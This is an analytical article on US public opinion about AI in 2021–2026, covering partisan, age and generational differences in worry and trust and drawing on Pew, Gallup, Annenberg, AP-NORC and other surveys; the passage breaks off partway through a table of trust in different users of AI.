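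The clearest evidence concerns trust in the government. Gottfried and colleagues asked how confident people were that the US government would regulate AI effectively. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. The parties changed places on this question, but the national figure again reflected little of the change, rising only from 62% to 67%.

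This reversal doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about AI, because people could have been rating the president both times. "The U.S. government" meant Biden's administration in the first survey and Trump's in the second. Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in AI companies also diverged, but by less. Elections don't change who runs those companies, so this suggests that partisan feeling had spread a little beyond the government.

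Party cues fit the Republican trend in worry about AI better than the Democratic one. Republicans became less worried between a survey under Biden and one under Trump. Worry among Democrats has risen 20 points since 2021, but 15 of those points came by August 2023, when Biden was president. A reaction against Trump can explain at most the last 5 points.

Republican politicians also took conflicting positions on AI in 2025, so a loyal Republican looking for the party's position could have found two. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* describes a growing split between the party's populists and its supporters in Silicon Valley. Ninety-nine senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited the states' power to regulate AI, and Senate Republicans began investigating the large AI companies over child safety.

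By September 2026 Trump's position was plain, yet 54% of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Only 31% of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI. If about 40% of adults are Republicans or lean that way, more than a fifth of Republicans did not approve, even if all the approvers were Republicans. Many Republican voters had evidently not adopted his view, although the share calling the pace too fast might have been even higher without him.

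### Testing political arguments and names

Experiments test the effect of politicians' words better than surveys taken years apart do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues investigated why AI had not polarised voters as other economic upheavals had. They preregistered their study and surveyed 11,418 people (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy) from 10 October to 4 November 2024, the day before the American presidential election.

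When asked how systems such as ChatGPT work, only 24% of respondents correctly chose prediction over fixed rules or a copy of how the human brain works. In the group that read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The third combined these predictions and promises. Participants could continue only after correctly answering questions about their statement.

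Everyone could then support one of three matching petitions, which the researchers had posted on the petition website Change.org. Among people who read no statement, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
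| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

The statements changed policy opinions in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement mostly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement made them less willing to sign the optimistic one. As a result, the balanced petition's share of willing signers rose by 3.9 percentage points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 after the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues describe this as a fall in polarisation.

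The statements also tended to weaken existing beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic. The two statements that mentioned job losses raised concern about them mainly among optimists. These patterns did not differ significantly between left and right or between the three countries. In some groups, such as people over 65 and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI, the statements instead increased polarisation.

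Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have had little to gain from making AI an issue. Populist parties want messages that divide people and get their own side to act, and the study's messages about AI did neither. Warnings about lost jobs also don't seem to win voters over to the centre-left's usual remedies, since they raised support for redistribution no more than the optimistic statement did.

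However, the effects on petitions were small, and the phrase "politicizing AI" in the paper's title covers mixed results. Two statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points, but the pessimistic one, the most likely basis for a campaign against AI, had no detectable effect. About 43% of the sample said they would sign, but only around 3% did so on the website. The statements' effects on policy opinions had disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

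More importantly for American opinion, the politician in the experiment was fictional and had no party, so the study tested arguments without party cues. Its result is compatible with the wide gaps of 2026, because an argument that doesn't divide people when a stranger makes it may still divide them when Trump does.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) tested the effect of a politician's name more directly. The firm surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told a random part of the sample that the idea came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator. The others read the proposal without his name.

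Without the name, 69% of people supported the proposal, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. With it, overall support was 64% and Republican support was 48%. The 5-point overall drop could be chance, because the margin of error for comparing two half-samples of this size is between 5 and 6 points. The 11-point drop among Republicans is probably real, but it is only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 10 points if Republicans made up a third of each half-sample.

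This is fairly good evidence that an opponent's name can reduce support for an AI policy somewhat. The effect was limited, though, since nearly half of Republicans still supported taking half of the companies' stock when they knew it was Sanders's idea, and the parties were already 23 points apart before Verasight mentioned him. The test doesn't show whether Trump's approval would make Republicans less worried about AI, which would have to be true for the explanation to hold. A pollster could find out by telling a random half of Republicans that Trump opposes slowing AI down, then asking both halves how worried they are.

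### Jobs, wealth and the environment

Democrats may also worry more about AI because it threatens things they care about more, whoever is president. In each of the thirteen areas that Annenberg's two surveys asked about, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm from AI. The gap ranged from 4 points for medical research to 21 for the environment. The next largest gaps were 16 points for jobs, 15 for the economy and 14 for household utility costs.

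The differences between the parties fit well with the explanation that their older disagreements carry over to AI. Democrats' extra pessimism is concentrated on AI's effects on the environment and the economy, subjects on which the parties disagreed long before ChatGPT. The gap on AI's overall impact is one of the narrowest, whereas it should be one of the widest if Democrats simply disliked AI because Trump favours it.

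Other surveys also find that people on the left are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of liberals, 65% of moderates and 56% of conservatives expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Democrats are also more worried about their own work. In Annenberg's late-winter survey, 35% of all Democrats and 21% of all Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Among those who were working, the figures are about 48% and 31%. The surveys don't show whether Democrats hold jobs that are more exposed to AI or worry more than Republicans in the same jobs.

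There is less evidence on wealth because these surveys didn't ask whether people feared that AI would make the rich richer. The closest evidence is the response to the stock proposal, which Democrats supported far more than Republicans did, even when Sanders's name wasn't attached to it. But Democrats might well support a public stake in any very profitable industry.

Concern about these issues explains the gaps of 2026 better than it explains the change since 2023. It could account for some of the rise among Democrats, as data centres spread and more people came to expect job losses. It does not explain why Republicans were 9 points less worried by 2025, unless they had come to value economic growth or competition with China more. A change of president is a more natural explanation for that fall, perhaps along with a fading association between AI and censorship.

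### The younger make-up of Democratic support

Pew Research Center's figures by age rule out age differences between the parties as the main explanation for the trend. Age alone might have explained it, because Democrats are younger on average than Republicans and worry has grown fastest among young adults.

Between 2023 and 2025, the shares of Democrats and Republicans more concerned than excited about AI moved 14 points relative to each other, and age differences between the parties cannot explain all of that shift. The share more concerned than excited rose by 5 points among adults under 30, from 42% to 47%, and fell by 7 points among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 52%, the largest fall in any age group. If every Democrat were under 30, every Republican were between 50 and 64, and party made no difference within an age group, Democrats would have gained 5 points and Republicans would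 have lost 7, a relative shift of 12 points. Both parties contain people of all ages, so age must have contributed far less than that.

Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about AI in 2025, even though the age difference between their supporters should have made Democrats less worried. Democrats have younger supporters, and 47% of adults under 30 were worried, still fewer than the 56% of people aged 65 and over.

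The 2026 party gaps need a separate check for the effect of age, because young adults had by then become the most pessimistic group on several questions. In a hypothetical split, 25% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans are under 30, 35% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans are 30 to 49, and the rest of each party is divided evenly between the two older groups. This split probably exaggerates the real age difference between the parties. Applying Annenberg's summer results for each age group to these shares gives the party gap that age alone would produce.

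| Answer, June–July 2026 | Actual party gap | Gap from age alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 5 | 2 |
| Negative for jobs | 16 | 2 |
| Negative for the environment | 21 | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 22 | 1 |

Age may therefore explain about a quarter of the party gap on the environment, where 67% of adults under 30 but only 35% of people over 65 expected harm. It explains almost none of the gap on regulation, because old and young gave similar answers. The calculation assumes that age makes the same difference in both parties. Young Democrats could be unusually worried for their age, for example, which would be a difference between the parties rather than an effect of Democrats having more young supporters.

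### What the parties want done, and whom they trust to do it

Democrats and Republicans share several aims. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers, and about half did about promoting technological innovation. Labow reports that the shares were similar in both parties for all three aims.

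Democrats and Republicans also support particular safety rules about equally. Verasight found that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans wanted AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 91% and 87% wanted independent reviews of them. It also found that 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans would let the government block the release of a system it found to pose a risk.

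Agreement like this is fairly easy to get, since nobody campaigns for AI to escape human control and Verasight's questions didn't mention the rules' possible drawbacks. The parties differ more when goals conflict. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans put more weight than Democrats on growing the economy and competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people in Politico's September poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries to reduce the danger from AI. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead.

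Republicans' emphasis on competition doesn't seem to come from a belief that the United States is losing. Seth and Quaggin report that in another Pew survey, only 30% of Republicans thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, compared with 43% of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 43% of all Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. The parties may disagree more about how much that race matters than about who is winning it.

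Republicans and Democrats disagree even more about which governments they trust to regulate AI. In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to do so effectively.

| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| United States: trust | 54% | 36% |
| United States: distrust | 38% | 56% |
| European Union: trust | 33% | 54% |
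| China: distrust | 81% | 73% |

Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. This may partly reflect views of the EU's approach to AI, since it has already passed a broad AI law, but it may also reflect feelings about the EU and Trump that are unrelated to AI. Republicans were already the more trusting party when the survey took place, two months after Trump's inauguration. The reversal that Gottfried and colleagues found between 2024 and 2026 had therefore apparently happened quickly, although the two surveys worded their questions differently.

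Few people in either party seem to distrust the government because they fear it will regulate AI too much. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said the government had done too much to regulate AI. People can also doubt the government's competence and still want it involved. In Verasight's survey, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought the government should have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety.

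Neither party has a secure lead on AI, and polls in September 2026 gave conflicting results. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that a *New York Times*/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage in voters' trust to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Where a poll doesn't offer "neither" as an answer, half-hearted choices could easily determine which party leads.

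When AP-NORC asked people which party they trusted more to do a good job of handling AI, 39% chose neither, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans. The difference between the parties is well within the margin of error.

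## How age groups differ, and whether the difference is generational

In November 2021, adults under 30 were the age group least worried about AI. By June 2026 they were about as worried as people over 65 and more worried than people aged 50 to 64. The table gives the share of each age group who told Pew Research Center that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
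|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Worry rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between December 2022 and August 2023. Over the next three years, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. In the other two groups, it ended within 3 points of its August 2023 level.

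The rise among adults under 30 and the fall among people aged 50 to 64 roughly cancelled out in the national figure, which was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. The younger group is roughly a fifth of the adult population and the older group roughly a quarter, so the rise added a little under 3 points to the national figure and the fall subtracted about 3.

Pew's article gives no margins of error for the age groups. If a fifth of the 2026 sample was under 30, the margin for that group is about 4 points (1.8 × √5), or more if Pew had to weight young people's answers heavily. The margin for the group's change since 2023, when the sample was three times as large, is about 5 points. The two big changes are well beyond that, but the 4-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups in 2026 could easily be chance. So could the latest fall among people aged 50 to 64, from 52% to 47%. The decline in that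 group is convincing mainly because it continued through three surveys in a row.

Adults under 30 also used to be the most excited about AI. In 2021, 25% of them were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of people over 65. By 2026, those shares had fallen to 11% and 4%, and adults under 30 were no longer more excited than people aged 30 to 49, whose share was 12%.

Gallup and Bentley University found a similar change among the young. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The figure for all adults was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, so the young went from 10 points below that figure to 8 points above it.

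This also shows that the national dip to 31% in 2025 came from older adults. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else fell from about 42% in 2023 to about 30% in 2025, while young adults became more negative about AI. The share among older adults then rose to about 37%, but Pew's surveys don't show a such a reversal, since worry among people aged 30 and over barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

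### The feelings of Gen Z

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, asked 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 whether AI gave them each of several feelings. They belong to Generation Z, or Gen Z, usually defined as people born between 1997 and 2012. Gallup reached the adults through its probability panel and most of the teenagers through parents on the panel. The table shows how many agreed for each feeling, with 2025 figures from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

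| AI makes me feel | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |

The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 3.6 points. If the earlier survey was as precise, the margin of error for a change between the two is about 5 points, and all three changes are larger than that.

Anxiety did not change significantly, and stood at 42% in 2026. The most common feeling in the survey was curiosity, at 49%. However, Walsh (2026) wrote in the press article *Frustration, Skepticism* that anger and anxiety were both growing, and quoted the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski calling them the most prevalent emotions.

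Gen Z's excitement about AI fell even though their use of it held steady, with about half using it at least weekly in both years. Among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points, to 44%, and hopefulness fell by 11, to 38%, but anger didn't rise measurably. Daily users were still far more positive than people who never used AI, of whom only 4% were excited and 59% were angry.

### Which age group is most negative depends on the question

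It would be simple to conclude from these surveys that the young now distrust AI most. Questions about trust give a more confusing picture.

| Question | More negative | Less negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 65 and over (59%), under 30 (55%) | 50–64 (47%) |
| Gallup: more harm than good | Under 30 (47%) | All adults (39%) |
| YouGov: trust in AI | Older adults | Younger adults |
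| Morning Consult: do not trust AI at all | 65 and over (48%) | Millennials (roughly half as many) |
| Morning Consult: net trust in AI brands | Gen Z (+4) | Millennials (+18) |

All of these results date from February to June 2026, so the differences between them probably have little to do with timing. In the February poll by YouGov (2026), 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal. Younger adults were more likely to trust it than older adults, but only a minority of each age group did. Younger adults were also more likely to expect AI to be good for the economy, though more of them expected a bad effect than a good one.

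Laughlin reports two Morning Consult results that seem to contradict each other. Gen Z adults had the lowest net trust in ten AI brands, at 4.1, compared with 17.7 for millennials, 13.6 for Generation X and 9.3 for baby boomers, the oldest group. Yet people over 65 were the most likely to say they didn't trust AI at all. Net trust in ChatGPT alone was lower among adults under 30 (12.9) and people over 65 (10.3) than among people aged 30 to 44 (26.3).

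One reason is that trusting AI is different from trusting AI brands. Gen Z also trusts consumer brands of all kinds less than other generations do, according to Laughlin, so part of its low score is unrelated to AI. But the gap with millennials was unusually wide for AI, so general distrust of brands probably isn't the whole explanation.

Net scores can also make groups that know little about the brands look more trusting than they are. On average, 58% of adults had no opinion of an AI brand, and these people count as neither trusting nor distrusting it. If 40% of young adults trusted a brand and 36% distrusted it, while 20% of older adults trusted it and 11% distrusted it, the older group would have the higher net score (9 against 4), even though twice the share of young adults trusted the brand. Laughlin doesn't give the "no opinion" share by age, so this is only a possibility. Inexperience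 may also explain some of the low trust in AI among people over 65.

Younger adults also use AI more, and people who use it more tend to trust its answers more, but young people can still expect AI to damage their prospects. The *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), from the Institute of Politics at Harvard Kennedy School, found both attitudes among 2,040 adults under 30 in November 2025. About half trusted AI with school and work tasks (52%) and tutoring (48%), but only 25% trusted it for medical advice and 18% for mental health support. And 44% expected AI to take away more opportunities from them than it created, while 14% expected the reverse.

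Pew and Laughlin still disagree about which age group is more pessimistic about AI's future effects. Pew reports that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. Laughlin concludes that pessimism about AI's effect on society is concentrated among older Americans, because boomers expected more harm than good in ten of eleven areas of life and millennials in none. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Laughlin's comparison leaves out Gen Z, which includes the youngest adults. Where they do conflict, Pew's probability panel is better evidence than Morning Consult's volunteers.

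### Age, period and cohort effects

A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old can have different opinions of AI for reasons other than their generation, though articles about Gen Z usually treat its change of mood as generational.

An age effect comes from how old people are. Someone looking for a first job may fear AI and stop fearing it once settled in a career, and the next group of 22-year-olds then does the same. A period effect comes from when the survey takes place, as when an event such as the release of ChatGPT changes opinion at every age at about the same time. A cohort effect, which is what "generational" ought to mean, comes from when people were born and stays with them. People who were at school when chatbots arrived might still be suspicious of AI at 60.

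A single survey can't separate age effects from cohort effects. In June 2026, every 25-year-old was born in 2000 or 2001, so if 25-year-olds were unusually worried, either their age or their year of birth could be the reason. A single survey also can't detect a period effect, because everyone answers in the same week.

Repeating the survey helps less than one might hope, because a person's birth year is always the survey year minus their age. Suppose worry changes by a points with each year of age, by p points with each calendar year, and by c points with each later year of birth. Then the total is

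a × age + p × year + c × (year − age) = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × year

No number of surveys can measure more than the two quantities in brackets on the right. Suppose worry rises by 3 points a year at every age. Age and birth year might have no effect, while changing conditions add 3 points a year for everyone (a = 0, c = 0, p = 3). Or people might gain a point with each year of age, each new birth year might start a point higher, and changing conditions might add only 2 points a year (a = 1, c = 1, p = 2). Every survey would give the same results in both cases. To choose between them, a researcher needs other knowledge, such as how fast ageing could plausibly change an opinion.

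This ambiguity affects steady trends, but sudden changes are easier to interpret. Between December 2022 and August 2023, worry rose by 13, 14, 16 and 16 points in Pew's four age groups, from youngest to oldest. People age little in eight months, and few move into a different age group, so the rise was a very clear period effect. The changes since then, a rise among the young and a fall among people in their fifties, need more analysis.

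### Whether newcomers could explain the rise among the young

Between 2021 and 2026, some adults turned 30 and left the under-30 group, while others turned 18 and joined it. If the newcomers were much more worried than the people they replaced, worry in the group would have risen without anyone changing their mind. That would be a true generational difference, and we can calculate how large it would have to be.

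The group aged 18 to 29 covers 12 birth years. Between November 2021 and June 2026, about 5 of them left and 5 new ones arrived, so about 7 of the 12 were in the group both times. Suppose the people in those 7 birth years had stayed at the 2021 figure of 31%, and call the newcomers' figure x. To give the 55% that Pew found in 2026, x has to satisfy

(7 × 31 + 5 × x) / 12 = 55

so x is about 89%. Nearly nine in ten of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited, a level that no age group has come near in any year.

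There is also some direct evidence about the newcomers, most of whom were between 18 and 22 in 2026. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, a newsletter article on the Gallup survey of Gen Z by a writer whose work the Walton Family Foundation supports, reports that people aged 14 to 21 were less anxious about AI than those aged 22 and over. Pew doesn't ask quite the same question, but the newcomers seem, if anything, calmer than the people already in the group, who very probably changed their minds.

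The calculation assumes that all birth years are equally large, which is roughly true, and that people aged 18 to 24 in 2021 were as worried as those aged 25 to 29. Pew doesn't publish that split, but the conclusion would hold even if the second assumption were far off. If 41% of the younger group and 17% of the older group had been worried, which also averages 31%, the newcomers would still need to reach about 75%. Chance error in the two surveys has a similar effect. If the true figures were 35% in 2021 and 51% in 2026, the newcomers would need to reach about 73%.

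Pew changed its wording after 2021, so comparing from December 2022 avoids any effect of that change. In that month, 29% of under-30s were worried, and at least 8 of the 12 birth years in the group were still in it in June 2026. If worry in those birth years had stayed at 29%, 107% of the newcomers would have had to be worried to produce the rise, so newcomers alone cannot explain it.

The same reasoning applies to the fall among people aged 50 to 64. That group covers 15 birth years, and about 12 of them were in it in both 2023 and 2026. If those people had stayed at 59%, the share among newcomers would have to be slightly below zero for the group to fall to 47%, which is impossible. Sampling error could make the real fall smaller than 12 points, but many people in their fifties and early sixties very likely became less worried.

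Gallup's Gen Z surveys show the same result using a different method. *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, the report on the 2025 survey, covers Americans born between 1997 and 2012, who were then 13 to 28. The 2026 survey covered people aged 14 to 29. Because the birth years are the same, the 14-point fall in excitement can't come from a new set of young people replacing an old one.

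Ageing is harder to rule out, since people who were 18 to 24 in 2021 had mostly finished their education and started looking for work by 2026. But people aged 25 to 29 had already done so by 2021, when only 31% of all under-30s and 34% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried about AI, so growing up didn't make most people worried then. Most likely, something happened after 2023 that bothered people at the start of adult life more than people in their fifties, which would be a period effect that varied with age.

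### Fear for entry-level jobs

The most popular explanation is that young people are trying to get the junior office jobs that AI seems well suited to doing, and have no career to fall back on. Axios reports that Hrynowski explains the rise in anger this way, and that the oldest members of Gen Z, who are already in the labour market, are the angriest. The greater anxiety among people aged 22 and over is also consistent with this explanation.

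Expectations of job losses have changed along with worry about AI. The table shows, for each age group, the share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and the change in the share who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in "more concerned", 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
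| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its worry rose. With only four groups, the match could be luck, though two lists of four have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into the same order at random. The same people also answered both questions, so if Pew happened to interview an unusually gloomy set of young adults in 2026, both of their figures would be too high.

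Gallup found a similar rise between 2025 and 2026. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who expected it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting fewer jobs was higher in both years, rising from 75% to 84%. Yet most people in that age range belong to the group whose worry fell in Pew's surveys, so expecting AI to reduce jobs isn't enough to make someone mainly worried about it. Worry may depend on whose jobs people have in mind. For example, a 58-year-old accountant might expect AI to take over bookkeeping, but only after they have retired.

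Gallup found that the share of Gen Z workers who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% in 2025 to 48% in 2026. The share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 20% to 15%.

The latest Harvard Youth Poll also found that 64% of adults under 30 considered AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). The poll interviewed 2,024 people from a probability panel between 30 September and 7 October 2026. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that rising prices ranked first, at 79%, followed by the power of large corporations and trade wars, both at 68%. A year earlier, Harvard IOP found that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48%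 for the outsourcing of jobs abroad and 31% for immigration. The 59% and 64% figures do not show a rise, because the earlier question was about job prospects and the later one was about financial security.

These questions name each threat and ask people to rate it, which makes it easy to say yes to several. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (spring 2026) asked people to name the national issue that concerned them most. Only 1% named jobs or unemployment, and too few named AI for the results to list it separately. In the same survey, 70% of students at four-year colleges expected their classmates to have difficulty finding a permanent job, but that question mentioned the state of the economy, not AI, and had just 342 respondents.

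Few young people say they have lost a job to AI. In a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, 3% said they had, 24% knew someone who had been affected, and 61% knew nobody who had (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). But nearly half of young people expected AI to have a negative effect on their careers in a survey that TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported the same week. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites research finding that AI job losses are much rarer than people think. It suggests that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff may explain some of the weak hiring of young office workers.

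This doesn't refute the jobs explanation, for two reasons. First, the 3% counts people who lost a job, while the fear is mainly about never getting one. When a company decides not to advertise a junior post, no one loses a job, so the decision doesn't show up in the 3%. Second, if young people read every week that AI is about to wipe out entry-level work, they may become worried about AI, and tell Pew so, whether or not the articles are right.

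If the explanation is right, college graduates should be the most worried, because they compete for office jobs. In Harvard IOP's 2025 poll, 49% of young graduates expected AI to take away opportunities on balance, compared with 42% of those who had no degree and weren't studying for one. This difference is in the expected direction but small. Graduates were also more likely to expect AI to create opportunities, 18% against 11%, so the main difference seems to be that they had more definite opinions.

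### Worry about learning

Young people have also spent more of their lives in classrooms with AI than anyone else, and many think it is bad for them. Gallup reports that 80% of Gen Z think AI tools are likely to make learning harder in the future, but the survey question was narrower and somewhat leading. Gallup asked about "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster", which suggests a tool for avoiding effort. On a more neutral question, 42% expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information, and 38% expected it to hurt their creativity. These were the most common answers, but not majorities.

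Concern about AI's effect on learning does not explain the change in mood well. Concern about critical thinking was about the same in 2025 and 2026, while excitement fell by 14 points. The age differences don't fit either. If AI's effect on schoolwork were the main cause, people still at school should be the most negative, but they are less anxious than people in their twenties. Younger members of Gen Z are also much less likely than older members to think AI will very likely make learning harder, and 56% of school students use AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults.

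Young people's belief in the benefits of AI did fall. The share of Gen Z who agreed that AI could help them get work done faster dropped from 66% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, and the share who agreed that it could help them learn faster dropped from 53% to 46%. This fits the loss of excitement rather well but explains the rise in anger less well.

Hrynowski told Walsh that students become less anxious and less angry when a trusted adult, such as a teacher, shows them how to use AI for learning. That may be true, but students who already like AI may also be more likely to take a class where the teacher uses it. The share of students who said their school had rules about AI rose from 51% to 74% in the same year, yet Gen Z as a whole became more negative about AI.

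### The environment, party and general pessimism

Young and old differ most clearly over environmental harm, though it gets less attention than jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were nearly twice as likely as people over 65 to expect AI to harm the environment. The Up and Up quotes several young people who bring up water and energy use unprompted. They are members of the newsletter's own community, so their comments show only that some young people have this complaint. Nobody seems to have measured how much environmental concern contributes to young people's overall worry about AI.

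Party could explain only a little of the difference between age groups. Democrats are more negative than Republicans on many questions about AI, but young adults don't lean Democratic strongly enough for this to matter much. In Harvard IOP's 2025 poll, 52% of young Democrats and 37% of young Republicans expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created. In spring 2026, Harvard IOP found that 43% of young adults were Democrats or leaned that way and 32% were Republicans or leaned that way. In September, YouGov found that the share calling AI's risks very serious was 24 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. If Democrats were that much more worried at every age, and everyone else was halfway between the parties, an 11-point Democratic lead would make young adults only 1.3 points more worried than a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

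Party could still matter if young Democrats turned against AI because Donald Trump supports it. The timing is consistent with this, as worry among under-30s rose from 39% in August 2024, under President Biden, to 47% and then 55% after Trump's return. But in the 2025 Harvard poll, young Republicans were almost as likely as young Democrats to see AI as a threat to their job prospects (59% compared with 66%). To settle the question, a pollster would have to publish several years of results for young Democrats and young Republicans separately.

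The last explanation is that young Americans have become gloomier about everything, and that AI has little to do with it. The autumn 2026 Harvard poll provides much evidence for this. Only 9% of young adults thought the country was heading in the right direction, and 69% were more fearful than hopeful about its future. For the first time, more of them expected to be worse off than their parents (27%) than better off (25%), although Peck and Talev note that the difference is within the margin of error. In autumn 2021, 39% expected to be better off and 17% worse off.

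General gloom must account for some of the worry about AI, but it doesn't fit the timing of the recent rise. John Della Volpe, who directs the Harvard poll, told Boles (2026), in *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*, that the "right direction" figure was 9% in spring 2024, then 13% in two later polls, then 9% again. Young people were about as gloomy about the country in 2024 as in 2026, yet their worry about AI rose by 16 points over roughly the same period. Their expectations for their own finances kept getting worse, which suggests that concerns about jobs and money played a part. But it is hard to say whether the financial pessimism or the worry about AI came first, because someone who thinks AI will take the good jobs has a reason to expect a poorer life than their parents had.

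Betsy Fischer Martin, the director of Harvard's Institute of Politics, told Boles that this generation grew up amid polarisation, distrust of institutions and COVID-19. "This is all they've known," she said. This generational explanation may be a good one for distrust of government, but the 2021 survey is evidence against it for AI. Most of today's young adults were already adults in 2021 and had had the same upbringing, yet they belonged to the age group that worried about AI least.

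The next few years should show whether young adults' present worry about AI will last. People born around 2000 will be in their thirties by the early 2030s, and most will have jobs. If they are worried because starting a career is hard, their worry should ease as they settle into work, and the next 20-year-olds should be the anxious ones. If they are still more worried than people born ten years earlier once both groups are settled in work, it will be fair to call the difference generational.

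## Whether people distrust AI or the companies that make it

Some researchers, including those at the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, argue that the public has no great objection to AI itself, only to the companies behind it. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots and about 34% trust AI companies. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% of them trust chatbots but not the companies.

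That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two questions set different standards. Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* asked participants how far they trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests" and companies "to do what is right". A chatbot can easily meet the first standard by helping with a job application, but a company has to treat its workers, its rivals and the environment decently to meet the second. The participants were also unusually keen on AI, since 67% of them used it for emotional support at least monthly. In the United States, only about half of adults use chatbots and few people have much confidence in the answers, so it isn't clear that Americans trust the tools either.

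Journalists often don't distinguish between trust in AI and trust in the companies that make it. The public relations firm Edelman found that Americans' trust in AI companies fell from 50% to 35% in five years, which Axios reported in *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024). Route Fifty's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (2025) gave the same figures as a fall in "trust in AI", without mentioning companies.

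Distrust of AI and distrust of the companies that make it need different remedies. Stricter liability or public ownership might reassure someone who distrusts OpenAI, but would do little to reassure someone who thinks any machine that can write essays will stop children from learning to write them.

If people object to the companies and not the technology, their trust in AI should depend on who is using it, and their worry about AI should rise and fall with their distrust of the companies. When people explain why they are worried, many should also mention companies.

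### Trust in different users of AI

In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults which people and institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly. The table gives net scores for ten of the sixteen on its list.

| Who uses AI | Net trust to use it responsibly |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Your family members | +7 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
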